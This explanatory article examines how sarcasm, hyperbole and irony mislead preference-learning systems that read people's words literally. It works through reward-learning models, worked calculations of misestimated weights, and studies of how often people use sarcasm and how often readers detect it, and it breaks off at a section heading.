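# Irony, hyperbole and sarcasm in learning preferences from language

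## What does it mean to learn what people want by taking their words literally?

Preference learning means inferring what a person wants from their choices, ratings or words, usually so that a machine can act on the answer. Words are the most convenient of these for the person, but people often say things they do not literally mean and trust the listener to work out the intended meaning.

A household assistant might hear three remarks from its owner in one evening. While the assistant plans a stew, the owner says "I'd rather not have onions." Later, the owner says "I'd kill for a coffee." When the assistant burns the dinner, the owner says "Great job."

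A literal learner treats each statement as a true report of what the speaker wants. It correctly concludes that the owner mildly dislikes onions. From the remark about coffee, it concludes that the owner would trade a human life for a cup, and so values coffee above nearly everything else. The owner does want coffee, but the learner greatly overestimates how much. From "Great job", it wrongly concludes that the owner likes burnt dinners, which gives it a reason to burn the next one.

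### From remarks to rewards

Researchers usually represent wants as a reward function, a rule that gives every action in every situation a number, with higher numbers for what the person wants more. A common simplification describes each action by its features and gives each feature a weight:

$$R(s,a) = w^\top \phi(s,a)$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, $\phi(s,a)$ lists which features are present (onions in the stew, coffee on the table, a burnt dinner), and $w$ holds one weight per feature. The reward is the sum of the weights of the features present. The owner might give onions a weight of −2, coffee +3 and burnt food −8. The assistant cannot see these weights, so preference learning in this form means estimating them.

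Evidence of what people want can come from their answers to direct questions. In the user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot asked each of 12 participants ten preference questions for each of two tasks and re-estimated the reward function after every answer. Evidence can also come from behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the starting point of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), a system observes an agent's actions and tries to infer the reward function behind them.

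For words, the literal learner is a real design. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, built one and called it "literal". Their motivating case is a household robot whose owner finds it charging in the right room and says "Great job." The model splits each remark into a sentiment score and the set of features that the remark is about. A complaint such as "I don't like seeing you in the kitchen" names its features. General praise and criticism name none, so the model credits them to whatever the robot has just done. It then looks for weights that would explain the sentiment, on the assumption that

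$$\zeta \sim \mathcal{N}(f^\top w,\ \sigma^2)$$

The sentiment $\zeta$ equals the total weight of the target features $f$, plus random noise, so positive words push the weights of those features up. In their data, "Keep it up excellent" scored +17, and that score was credited to the learner's last move. The equation has no term for positive words that express displeasure, so a sarcastic "Great job" about a burnt pan raises the weight on burning.

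Sumers and colleagues found that the method does learn. They tested it in a game in which a human teacher, who could see what coloured shapes were worth, sent chat messages to a learner who could not. Over ten rounds with live teachers, the literal model averaged 34.7% of the best possible score, against 44.3% for human learners, who had the small advantage of seeing their score. A second model, called "pragmatic", reached 42.8%. It adds rules for what teachers leave unsaid, counting a bare "pink circles" as approval and reducing the weight of features that a remark does not mention, but it still takes praise literally.

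The model in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) infers a speaker's preferences partly from their choice of words. If a traveller says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when they could have called the same flight "the expensive flight", that suggests the airline matters more to them than the price. The model assumes that speakers choose words partly to get the right flight booked and partly to describe their reward function faithfully. So even a model that considers why people choose their words can assume that those words describe their preferences faithfully.

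### Why behaviour does not settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that watching what people do is not enough to learn what they want. A designer therefore can't solve the problem of misleading speech by ignoring it and observing behavior instead. Someone who eats burnt toast every morning may like it burnt, or may be bad at using the toaster.

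They treat a person as a reward function $R$ combined with a "planner" $p$. The planner is everything that turns wants into behavior, including forgetfulness, bias and poor planning. It takes $R$ and produces the person's policy $\pi$, a full account of what they would do in every situation, so $p(R) = \pi$. An observer sees at most $\pi$ and has to infer both $R$ and $p$ from it. Any reward function fits, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces $\pi$.

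That planner is silly, but others are harder to dismiss. Let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ whatever $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

and a person who competently pursues one set of goals behaves exactly like a person who has the opposite goals and gets everything backwards. Armstrong and Mindermann give a more lifelike version from poker. Alice holds a full house. Only four tens would beat it, and Bob has been playing as if he had them. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants the money and reckons, from the odds, that Bob's hand is weaker. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and judges from his manner that he does hold the tens. The two reward functions are exact negatives of each other and the action is the same.

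The usual way to break such a tie is to prefer the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, but this does not break the tie. Flipping both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so a reward function and its negative come out about equally simple. Some absurd pairs are close to the simplest possible, such as one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to act this way. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, without a proof, that any account of a human being that people would find reasonable is longer than these, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. More observation would not help either, because the argument already assumes the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly.

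An obvious objection is that people routinely work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as rational and which goals are likely, and that these "normative assumptions" do not come from observation. *Is my result wrong*, an essay replying to critics, agrees with both sides: nobody can infer preferences from behaviour without assumptions, but the assumptions that humans share make it possible, at least in typical situations.

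### What trusting a statement assumes

One such assumption could be that people's statements about what they want are true. The essay *Normative assumptions* asks why we shouldn't learn about human values by asking humans. If Alice said she was after the money, that would decide between the two readings of her call.

The same essay objects that people lie, mislead and hold biased views of themselves. Training a system on a database of known lies has the same problem, since the labels in the database are human statements too. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. *Why we need a theory of human values* points out that in extreme and unprecedented situations, people's stated preferences could conflict with the preferences implied by their choices, and the designer would have to decide which to believe.

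These objections concern different weaknesses, and it helps to take the assumption apart. Trusting a statement means assuming that the speaker

1. knows what they want (call this self-knowledge),
2. intends to convey it (sincerity), and
3. conveys it through the literal meaning of the words (literalness).

The assumption of self-knowledge fails for the film viewer in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, who is still finding out which films they like. It may fail more deeply if people construct their preferences, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues, because the speaker may then have no settled preference to report. The assumption of sincerity fails when someone tries to mislead. In the coffee and burnt dinner examples, the owner knows what they want and is trying to communicate it, so only the assumption of literalness fails.

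*Logic and Conversation* (Grice, 1975) gives the standard explanation of how someone can say something false and still be trying to inform. Grice supposed that people in conversation follow a Cooperative Principle, roughly that each makes the contribution the exchange requires, along with more specific maxims such as "Do not say what you believe to be false." A liar breaks this maxim quietly, and so misleads. But a speaker can also flout it, Grice's term for breaking a maxim so blatantly that the hearer cannot mistake this for an attempt to deceive.

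*Logic and Conversation* gives an example of irony in which X has betrayed A's secret to a business rival, and A's audience knows it. A says "X is a fine friend." The audience can see that A does not believe this, and they know that A knows they can see it. Unless the remark is pointless, A must be getting at some related claim, and the most obviously related one is the contradictory of what A said. The audience can only reason this way by assuming that A is still cooperating.

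Speech is nonliteral when the speaker means something other than the literal meaning and intends the hearer to recognise the difference. It causes special trouble for preference learning because a way of speaking, much like one of Armstrong and Mindermann's planners, turns what a person wants into something observable. A sincere diner who enjoys charred food and a sarcastic diner who hates it will both say "Great job." Trusting people's statements was supposed to distinguish a reward function from its negative, but a statement that may be sarcastic is consistent with both.

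### Hyperbole, irony and sarcasm

Hyperbole is deliberate, open exaggeration, usually to express a feeling or add emphasis. In *HIP*, a method for identifying hyperbole in texts, Burgers, Brugman and colleagues define it as "an expression that is more extreme than justified given its ontological referent" (the thing it describes). Popa-Wyatt, in *Expressing affect with hyperbole and hyperbolic figures*, argues that the exaggeration is only a means to emphasis. The speaker stretches the gap between how things are and how they expected or wanted them to be, and so shows surprise or some other feeling about it. On this view, "I'd kill for a coffee" carries information about how strongly the speaker wants coffee but gives no usable figure, and extracting that information requires a model of why a speaker would exaggerate.

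Understatement is the opposite of hyperbole. Grice's example is saying "He was a little intoxicated" about a man who has broken up all the furniture. A literal learner that hears "I wouldn't say no to a coffee" from someone desperate for one will give coffee too little weight.

Verbal irony uses words that suggest the opposite of the attitude the speaker means to convey. *An Eye-Tracking Investigation of Written Sarcasm Comprehension* gives the example of saying "The weather is great today!" in the pouring rain. Sarcasm is verbal irony used to criticise or mock, usually by praising something bad. In an example from *An Experimental Study on Sarcasm Comprehension in School Children*, a ruined roast chicken earns the comment "Congratulations, perfect cooking!" *Sarcasm use in Turkish* notes that some researchers treat sarcasm and irony as interchangeable, some treat sarcasm as a type of irony,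 and some keep the two apart. The distinction hardly matters for a preference learner, because in both cases the speaker means the opposite of the apparent attitude.

Distrusting praise would be the wrong fix, because criticism can also be sarcastic. *Cross-cultural nuances in sarcasm comprehension* describes the rarer sarcastic compliment: a friend who insists that they are bad at basketball wins a major tournament and is told, "You're absolutely hopeless at basketball!"

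A speaker can be ironic while saying something she believes. A mother walks into her son's messy room and says "I love children who keep their rooms clean." A learner who took her literally would get her general preference right but miss her complaint about this room. Dynel (2017), in *The Irony of Irony*, argues that such cases still depend on open untruthfulness, but in what the speaker pretends to imply. The mother's remark seems irrelevant unless it implies that her son's room is clean. She only pretends to imply this, and the listener reverses the pretended compliment to find the criticism.

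### Untruths that are not figures of speech

Several other kinds of statement also misreport what a person wants, but nonliteral speech differs because the speaker expects the hearer to notice that the words don't match the meaning.

With an honest error the speaker has not noticed the gap either. Someone orders the hottest curry, sincerely says they will love it, and cannot finish it. With a lie the speaker hopes that nobody notices. The traditional definition, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), is a statement that the speaker believes false, made to another person with the intention that this person believe it. An owner who is hiding a sweet tooth from the family and tells the assistant "I don't like cake" has that intention, or something very close to it. (Strictly, on this definition nobody can lie to a robot, because the speaker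 must take the addressee for a person.)

A polite white lie is a lie told with kinder motives. In the encyclopedia's example, Teresa asks her husband whether her new dress looks good, and he says "Yes" although he finds it ugly and too tight. In *Humor Styles Predict Self-Reported Sarcasm Use in Interpersonal Communication*, a co-worker responds to a terrible haircut by saying "Your hair looks amazing" in a sarcastic tone. Both speakers praise something they think looks bad, and both may be trying to spare someone's feelings. But unlike the husband, who needs Teresa to believe him, the co-worker needs the listener to recognize that the praise is insincere.

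Strategic overstatement is related to hyperbole in the same way. Suppose three housemates share an assistant, and one who mildly dislikes onions says "I can't bear onions" so that the assistant will give that wish extra weight. Another housemate might use the same words as ordinary exaggeration. The strategic speaker needs the assistant to take the words literally, while the other would be surprised if it did.

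So a learner cannot tell from the wording which kind of statement it has heard, and even an ironic manner doesn't settle it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Yin, who has no girlfriend but wants his friend Bolin to think he has one. Bolin already suspects a secret romance. Yin answers, "Yeah, right, I have a girlfriend," hoping Bolin will discount the irony and believe the words, so his joke is a lie. But a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" is not lying if both understand the phrase to mean that she does not wish to see him.

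A speaker who uses irony expects a particular person to recognise it. *Lying and irony* (Giora, 2018) describes irony as a pretence that speaker and addressee both recognise, though the uninitiated may not. An assistant can easily be among the uninitiated. If it burns dinner, its owner may say "Great job" to it but intend the irony for a spouse across the table, who can smell the burnt food.

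## What goes wrong when a learner takes exaggeration and sarcasm at face value?

A literal learner turns each remark into a number, so when it misreads a remark, it stores the wrong number and acts on it. The literal model of Sumers and colleagues is a clear early example, simple enough to work through by hand. Language models have since replaced most of its parts, but some of its successors still assume that people mean their remarks literally.

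### From a chat message to a weight

To collect examples of teaching, Sumers and colleagues had 208 people play their game with coloured shapes in pairs, with one teacher and one learner. On each of ten levels, the learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and +10 points. An object's colour determined whether its points were positive or negative, and its shape determined how many it was worth. The teacher's feedback included praise or criticism, such as "Not a good move", in 63% of rounds. Descriptions such as "I think Yellow is bad" appeared in 34%, and advice such as "Top left would have been better" in 6%.

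The literal model handles a message in four steps:

1. It splits the message at punctuation marks and sorts each piece into praise or criticism, description, or advice, using a classifier that the researchers trained on 685 examples from pilot games.
2. It works out which features the piece is about. Advice, for example, is about the features of the objects in the corner that the teacher names.
3. It scores the sentiment with VADER, a free program for rating the tone of social media posts, and multiplies the score by 30.
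4. It adjusts its estimates of the weights to fit the score.

VADER relies on a long list of words that ten people rated from −4 to +4. The documentation, PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, gives the average rating of "great" as 3.1, "good" as 1.9 and "horrible" as −2.5. Hutto, Klein and colleagues, in *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, add up the ratings of the words in a text, with adjustments for things like negation and capital letters, and squeeze the total $s$ into the range from −1 to 1:

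$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

The fourth step is a Bayesian linear regression. The learner starts with a prior for each weight that has mean 0 and variance 25, which makes it about 95% sure that the weight lies between −10 and +10. It treats each score as the true weight plus noise with variance ½. (Sumers and colleagues chose this figure, and the multiplier of 30, by trying out a range of values.) If $n$ remarks with scores $\zeta_1, \dots, \zeta_n$ all concern the same single feature, the estimate of its weight comes to

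$$\hat{w} = \frac{2\,(\zeta_1 + \dots + \zeta_n)}{0.04 + 2n}$$

The 0.04 comes from the prior and pulls the estimate towards zero. It is tiny next to $2n$, so the estimate is almost exactly the average of the scores.

The researchers paired 148 new participants with artificial learners in a live test. The literal model earned 34.7% of the best possible score. A neural network that learned to predict the weights directly from the messages did about as well, at 35.0%.

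The "pragmatic" version, which came close to human learners, assigns a score of +15 when VADER detects no sentiment in a text. After each update, it makes a second update, with a score of −30, to every feature the first did not change. Neither rule can change the positive score for praise into a negative one, even when the praise is sarcastic.

### One sarcastic "Great job"

Sumers and colleagues did not look for sarcasm or measure its effect, though their data may contain some because they kept the messages of frustrated teachers. The following calculation applies their settings to a case they did not consider.

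Suppose burning the dinner has a true weight of −8. The assistant burns it, and the owner says "Great job." Only "great" has a rating, so $s = 3.1$ and VADER's score is $3.1/\sqrt{24.61}$, or about 0.62. Multiplying by 30 gives about 18.7. After each of the next two burnt dinners, the owner speaks literally and says "Not a good move", which scored −10 in the original data.

| Remark | Score | Estimated weight of burning dinner |
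|---|---|---|
| "Great job" | +18.7 | +18.4 |
| "Not a good move" | −10 | +4.3 |
| "Not a good move" | −10 | −0.4 |

After the first sincere criticism, the learner still believes that the owner likes burnt dinners, and after the second it believes the owner is roughly indifferent to them. It would take 14 such criticisms to bring the estimate down to the true value of −8. Without the earlier sarcastic remark, a single criticism would have put the estimate at −9.8.

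This happens partly because the sarcastic remark is stronger than the sincere ones. People who criticise politely say "not good", which VADER scores as mildly negative, while sarcastic praise can use the strongest words. The learner also never discounts a remark for being implausible. Its prior gave about a 95% chance that the weight was between −10 and 10, yet one remark moved its estimate to 18.4. Because the noise variance is ½ and the prior variance is 25, each remark counts fifty times as much as the prior.

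Making the sarcasm more obvious doesn't help. If the owner writes "GREAT job", VADER treats the capitals as emphasis and the score rises to about 21.1. The code contains a list of seven idioms with scores set by hand, but the only ironic one is "yeah right", at −2.

The "pragmatic" version would do worse than the literal one here. Both would raise the weight of burning by the same amount, but the pragmatic version would also lower the weights of whatever the assistant had not done, including cooking the dinner properly.

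### What has replaced the word list

Few people would build this learner today. The closest modern equivalent is *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025), designed for cars and robot arms that a person can correct by hand while talking. It keeps the linear reward function and the Gaussian update, but uses language models to interpret what the person says. One model picks out the features that a remark is about. Another proposes how much each weight should change and gives a confidence between 0 and 1. When the confidence is high, the update follows the words and nearly ignores the physical correction, which counts for more when the confidence is low.

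QuickLAP is a big improvement on a word list because its language models also receive a description of the scene and of what the person's correction changed. A word list contains no information about whether the dinner is burnt. In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, QuickLAP learned weights closer to the intended ones than either physical corrections or language did alone. One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it, and QuickLAP balanced the two signals well enough to avoid learning the wrong thing.

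Sarcasm would produce the opposite conflict, in which the person's actions show what they want but their words are misleading. For example, a driver might steer away from some traffic cones while saying "Lovely, let's get even closer." If the language model interprets this literally with high confidence, the update discounts the steering, which was the good evidence. Abi Nader and colleagues assume that the proposed change is an unbiased estimate of what the person wants, meaning that its errors average out, and they list this among the system's limitations. Literal readings of sarcasm would violate this assumption because they all err toward praise.

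Other systems differ in how much of the reward they take from language. The system in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) has a language model write the code of a reward function from a user's stated preference, so a misreading can go directly into the reward. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) introduces FLEX, which uses language only to decide which features matter, and learns from demonstrations how much they matter and in which direction. That should make FLEX fairly resistant to sarcasm, because the robot can still learn from "Great job spilling coffee on my laptop" that the laptop is important. However, somebody has to demonstrate the task, and the demonstrations alone must show what the person prefers.

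Researchers who train language models have also moved away from reducing feedback to one sentiment score. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, train a model to judge pairs of answers and give it extra reward when its critique resembles one a person wrote, but only if it also picked the answer the person preferred. A sarcastic critique could therefore teach the model a bad reason, but the separate preference label keeps it from learning the opposite preference.

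The method in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) has no such label. The model learns which answers tend to receive which comments, and the user then asks for an answer of the kind that receives a chosen positive comment. Written as probabilities, the model prefers an answer $o$ to a prompt $x$ in proportion to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\; p(c^+ \mid x, o)$$

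where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training and $c^+$ is the positive comment. If $c^+$ is "Great job", and terrible answers often receive a sarcastic "Great job", then the second factor is high for terrible answers too. Dropping the numerical score does not remove the problem when the same words follow both very good and very bad work. How much of this there is in real users' replies to AI systems is a separate matter.

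### Why sarcasm is worse than random noise

One might hope that sarcasm is just another source of error, and that a learner with enough data can average it away. This would be roughly true if sarcasm struck at random. Suppose that each remark about a feature with weight $w$ has the wrong sign with probability $e$. The average remark is then

$$(1-e)\,w + e\,(-w) = (1-2e)\,w$$

If the learner gets 10% of signs wrong, every weight shrinks to 80% of its true size. Something worth −10 looks like −8, and something worth −4 looks like −3.2. The learner underestimates how much the person cares, but it still ranks everything correctly as long as fewer than half of the signs are wrong.

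Reward models, which learn to score a language model's answers from human ratings, can tolerate many random errors in those ratings. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested this by replacing a share of the training labels with random ones. Accuracy on a standard test was 80.4% with a quarter of the labels random and 75.7% with half. It fell to 53.2%, close to guessing, only when all of them were random. Random errors can do more harm than this, though. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that a 10% increase in reversed preferences can cut a trained model's performance by 30%.

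But people do not choose at random when to be sarcastic. Someone says "Great job" sarcastically because the job was bad. Suppose an owner is sarcastic about 10% of mild failures, which have a true weight of −4, and about 40% of severe ones, which have a true weight of −10. (These rates are only for illustration.) The averages come out as

$$\text{mild: } (1-0.2)(-4) = -3.2 \qquad\qquad \text{severe: } (1-0.8)(-10) = -2.0$$

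so the learner now thinks that severe failures are better than mild ones. Given a choice between oversalting the soup and setting fire to it, it would choose the fire. Collecting more remarks only makes it more certain of this, because −3.2 and −2.0 are the values on which its estimates settle.

In this example, the order reverses once the owner is sarcastic about more than 34% of severe failures. At 50%, a severe failure looks neutral, and beyond that it looks good. These thresholds are lower if sarcastic praise is stronger than sincere criticism. With the scores of +18.7 and −10 from the burnt dinners, burning looks neutral when 35% of the remarks are sarcastic.

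Researchers who study errors in preference data have begun to account for this kind of pattern. Xu and colleagues criticize earlier methods for assuming a fixed rate of reversed preferences, and they let the rate depend on the content instead. Their model predicts the rate from the length of the answers, how hard the text is to read, and how large the difference in quality appears to be. These are sensible signs that a rater is tired or confused, but not that the rater is being sarcastic. The apparent difference in quality might still be related to sarcasm.

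Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, go further and estimate a separate reliability for each comparison between two answers. A comparison that strongly contradicts the rest loses influence, and the method can eventually count it in reverse. In their tests on a language model, reversing 10% to 30% of the labels did not reduce the quality of the result. They also prove a limit on how well anyone can spot a reversed label from a single judgement. If $d$ is the true difference in reward between the two answers, then even someone who knows the true rewards, and thinks that reversed and normal labels are equally likely, will be wrong at least this often:

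$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

The probability is 50% for $d = 0$, 27% for $d = 1$, and under 2% for $d = 4$. This seems encouraging at first, because sarcasm about a disaster should be among the easiest reversals to spot.

However, the learner needs roughly correct rewards to begin with. The method of Luo and colleagues starts from an ordinary fit that trusts every label, and their guarantee assumes that this fit points in the right direction. They note that reversing all the labels and reliabilities together fits the data equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same symmetry between a competent person and one with the opposite goals who gets everything backwards. When sarcasm is concentrated on the worst outcomes, the initial fit can be wrong about those outcomes, and sincere criticisms of them may then look like errors.

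### When exaggeration does harm

Exaggeration does not change the sign of a preference, and it often does no harm. Suppose the owner exaggerates everything fivefold, so that a weight of −2 for onions becomes −10, +3 for coffee becomes +15, and −8 for burnt food becomes −40. The option with the highest reward stays the same, because every reward is multiplied by the same positive number. Abi Nader and colleagues rescale the learned and true weights to the same length before comparing them, so that only the direction and relative importance of preferences count.

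There are exceptions even for one person. The learner of Sumers and colleagues picks a plausible set of weights at random from its current beliefs and then takes the best option under those weights. Exaggeration makes the estimates larger but leaves the uncertainty around them the same, so the learner settles on its favourite sooner and experiments less. Something similar happens with language models. A common training method, which Xu and colleagues describe, keeps the new model close to an older one and gives each answer a probability proportional to

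$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

where $r$ is the learned reward and $\beta$ sets how strongly the older model holds the new one back. Doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so the new model drifts further from the old one than its designers intended.

Uneven exaggeration does more serious harm. Suppose the owner exaggerates fivefold about coffee but talks plainly about food. The assistant is minding a stew and can make coffee only by letting the stew burn. The coffee is really worth 3 and the stew 8, so making coffee has a value of 3 − 8 = −5 and the assistant should stay at the stove. The literal learner computes 15 − 8 = +7 and makes the coffee. It would do the same if the owner exaggerated about coffee by any factor above about 2.7. Most people probably exaggerate more about some subjects than others, such as hunger or the weather.

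VADER limits this damage because its score can never exceed 1, so no remark can score more than 30 in the learner of Sumers and colleagues. An intensifier adds little, since "good" scores about 13.2 and "extremely good" about 14.8. But if an owner calls weak tea "horrible" and a burnt dinner "not good", the scores are about −16.3 and −10.2, and the learner treats weak tea as the worse problem. QuickLAP itself sets no such limit, because its language model can output a change of any size.

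Exaggeration also matters when a learner adds up the preferences of several people. Suppose three housemates share an assistant. One has a weight of −2 for onions and the other two have +1.5 each, so the total is +1 and onions should go in the stew. If the first housemate habitually exaggerates threefold, the learner records −6, the total becomes −3, and the onions stay out. The learner still ranks each person's own preferences correctly, but it gives the one who exaggerates three times the influence. Rescaling everybody's weights to the same overall size would correct for this, but it would also erase the difference between a person who cares a great deal about food and one who hardly notices it.

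Finally, some exaggerations sound like rules. One user in Lin and colleagues' flight-booking game asked for "anything but american". The hidden preferences in that game ranged from −1 to +1 for each feature, so the user's dislike of American Airlines was limited, and a good enough price or a short enough journey could outweigh it. A learner that read the request as an absolute constraint would give the airline a weight of minus infinity and reject an American flight even if it was better than the alternatives in every other way.

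The older learner avoided this problem because it treated negation crudely. VADER lists "never", "rarely" and "seldom" together as negations, so "I never enjoy onions" and "I rarely enjoy onions" receive the same score. Newer systems can capture what a person said much more exactly. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a language model turns comments from people with paralysis into settings for an assistive robot, with a default and IF/THEN exceptions. One such rule makes the robot keep a greater distance when it approaches from the user's side. A user who says "Never come near me from the left" after one clumsy approach may only want the robot to be more careful, but the remark could easily become a rule against approaching from the left.

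FLEX has a similar weakness, even though it ignores how strongly people express themselves. One of its operations deletes features that a language model judges irrelevant to the user's correction. If someone shouts "All I care about is my laptop!", a literal reading would delete everything else the robot was trying to avoid. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses a related inference. When people explain a choice between two mushrooms by their colour and shape, the learner concludes that weight does not matter to them. This inference is useful when the explanation is accurate, but an exaggerated explanation would teach the learner to ignore things the person does care about.

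Treating every "never" as an exaggeration would also be unsafe. A person with a peanut allergy who says "Never put peanuts in my food" means it literally, and no saving in time or money should outweigh that instruction.

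## How often do people speak this way, and how well do other people understand them?

How much sarcasm harms a literal learner depends on how often people use it. The rates in the burning soup example, 10% and 40%, were assumptions. Most of the real measurements come from people talking to other people.

Gibbs (2000), in *Irony in talk among friends*, recorded 62 ten-minute conversations between college students and their friends. Irony appeared in 8% of the turns, counting sarcasm, jocularity, hyperbole, rhetorical questions and understatement. Gibbs and Colston, in *The Cambridge Handbook of Irony and Thought*, illustrate jocularity with "You're such a total failure", said to someone who has just achieved an important goal, and hyperbole with "Mary owns a million pairs of shoes." A learner that took these remarks literally would get the sign of the preference wrong in the first but not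 the second, so it would have reversed a preference in fewer than 8% of turns. But many turns express no preference at all, so these reversals could make up well over 8% of the remarks that praise or criticise something.

Sarcasm is also more common in some situations than in others. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) asked 188 English speakers to type replies to Steve, an imagined friend or colleague, in a series of situations, many of them written to be annoying. In one, Steve, who does almost everything at the last minute, complains that the rest of his team is too laid back. The researchers asked about sarcasm only after participants had finished replying. Participants then rated 31% of their roughly 7,000 replies as at least somewhat sarcastic. Jang and Frassinelli give 8–12% as the more usual rate, citing Gibbs and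 a study of online debates.

An assistant that has burnt the dinner is in much the same position as Steve. A rate of 31% is uncomfortably close to the 34% that reversed the learner's ranking in the soup example. The comparison is loose, though, because a sarcastic reply doesn't have to contain praise. For example, when Steve gives a watering can to someone who owns no plants, one reply is "Maybe I will use it as an outside shower."

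Product reviews would be a closer match to the feedback a learner receives, but datasets of sarcastic reviews can't be used to estimate how often reviewers are sarcastic. *iSarcasm* (Oprea and Magdy, 2019) describes a collection of Amazon reviews with 486 sarcastic examples and 844 others. Its creator had asked people to find pairs of reviews, one sarcastic and one not.

Nobody appears to have published how often people use irony, hyperbole or sarcasm in messages to AI assistants. *ParaS2S* (2025), a benchmark for voice assistants, includes requests that read as entirely positive but could be sarcastic in the right tone of voice, such as "Wow, you're really on top of things today!" A language model wrote these requests for the benchmark, so they don't show how often real users talk this way. People might be less sarcastic with a machine because it could miss the sarcasm, or more sarcastic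 because they don't need to spare its feelings.

### Why people don't just say what they mean

Roberts and Kreuz (1994), in *Why Do People Use Figurative Language?*, asked people why they would use a particular figure of speech and sorted the answers into a list of goals. They covered eight figures, including hyperbole, irony and understatement. Each figure had its own combination of goals, though some goals were common to several figures.

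A learner can infer more about a speaker's feelings from some of these goals than from others. *How to Make a Mountain out of a Molehill* (Cano Mora, 2006) distinguishes nine functions of hyperbole in the British National Corpus, a large collection of written and spoken English. Emphasis, evaluation and surprise all reveal something about how the speaker feels. But the list also includes humour and making a story more interesting, and someone who exaggerates for those reasons may have no strong feelings about the subject. "I'd kill for a coffee" could come from someone who badly wants one or someone telling a funny story about their morning.

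Sarcasm has an even wider range of uses. According to Jang and Frassinelli, people use it to mock, criticise more harshly, be funny, bond with someone and save face. So even if a learner correctly interprets "Great job" as criticism, that doesn't establish how serious the criticism is. The owner may be furious or teasing the assistant about a slightly overdone potato.

Evaluations are the remarks most useful to a preference learner, and there are good reasons to expect nonliteral speech in them. Carston and Wearing (2015), in *Hyperbolic language and its relation to metaphor and irony*, argue that speakers use hyperbole both to shift a meaning along a scale and to evaluate the thing described. Popa-Wyatt argues that exaggeration stresses a gap between expectation and reality. If so, it is natural both in praise, when expectations are exceeded, and in complaint, when they are disappointed,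 so a learner should not treat exaggeration as a sign of displeasure.

Sarcasm has a clearer link to displeasure. *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* (Jang and Frassinelli, 2025) draws on earlier work that found a strong link between speakers' annoyance and how sarcastic their remarks were. If that holds for people who use AI systems, sarcasm will be most common right after the system does something wrong, when it most needs correcting.

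### How often readers get it wrong

People find tone hard to convey in writing, and they underestimate the difficulty. Five experiments in *Egocentrism over e-mail* (Kruger et al., 2005) suggest that people tend to believe they communicate better over email than they do. The reader has only the words, without a voice or gestures. The writer "hears" the message in the intended tone and has trouble imagining how it will sound to someone who doesn't know that tone. Someone who sarcastically types "Great job" to an assistant may therefore see no need to add a hint.

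To measure how much sarcasm readers miss, researchers need to know what the writers meant. For their iSarcasm dataset, Oprea and Magdy asked Twitter users to supply one sarcastic tweet and three ordinary ones that they had already posted. The dataset's ratio of about one sarcastic tweet to five others therefore comes from its design. The users also had to explain why each sarcastic tweet was sarcastic and make the same point plainly. One user had thanked an author for being "so entertaining" at a book signing and added "You did not disappoint!" The user explained that the author had berated them and accused them of lying.

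Three readers then judged each tweet in a test set of 459, and the majority decided its label:

| | Readers said sarcastic | Readers said not sarcastic |
|---|---|---|
| Writer meant sarcasm | 61 | 26 |
| Writer did not | 50 | 322 |

The readers missed 30% of the intended sarcasm, and 45% of the tweets they labelled sarcastic were sincere. They also often disagreed with one another, with each pair of readers scoring between 0.36 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

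Those false alarms would matter even more in ordinary conversation, where sarcasm is rarer. Suppose that 8% of remarks are sarcastic and that readers make errors at the same rates as in the table. Out of 1,000 remarks, readers would catch 56 of the 80 sarcastic ones and wrongly label 124 of the 920 sincere ones as sarcastic. A learner that reversed the meaning of every remark labeled sarcastic would misread 148 remarks (the 24 missed and the 124 mislabeled), while a learner that took every remark literally would misread only the 80 sarcastic ones.

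On these assumptions, reversing the remarks that readers judge sarcastic helps only if more than about 16% of all remarks are sarcastic. The calculation probably underestimates people in a real kitchen, who can hear the owner's voice and see how the dinner turned out. Readers might also be more cautious about calling a remark sarcastic if they knew that sarcasm was rare. Still, the calculation shows why a learner can't count on improving by copying human judgements of sarcasm.

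The same paper reports a similar result for an older set of tweets, 831 of which carried a tag such as #sarcasm. An earlier team had removed the tags and asked people to judge the tweets, and they labelled 58% of these tweets as not sarcastic. Some of those labels were surely right, because a tweet can carry the tag while complaining about sarcasm. Writers may also add a tag because the words alone would not make the sarcasm clear.

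### Which remarks readers misjudge

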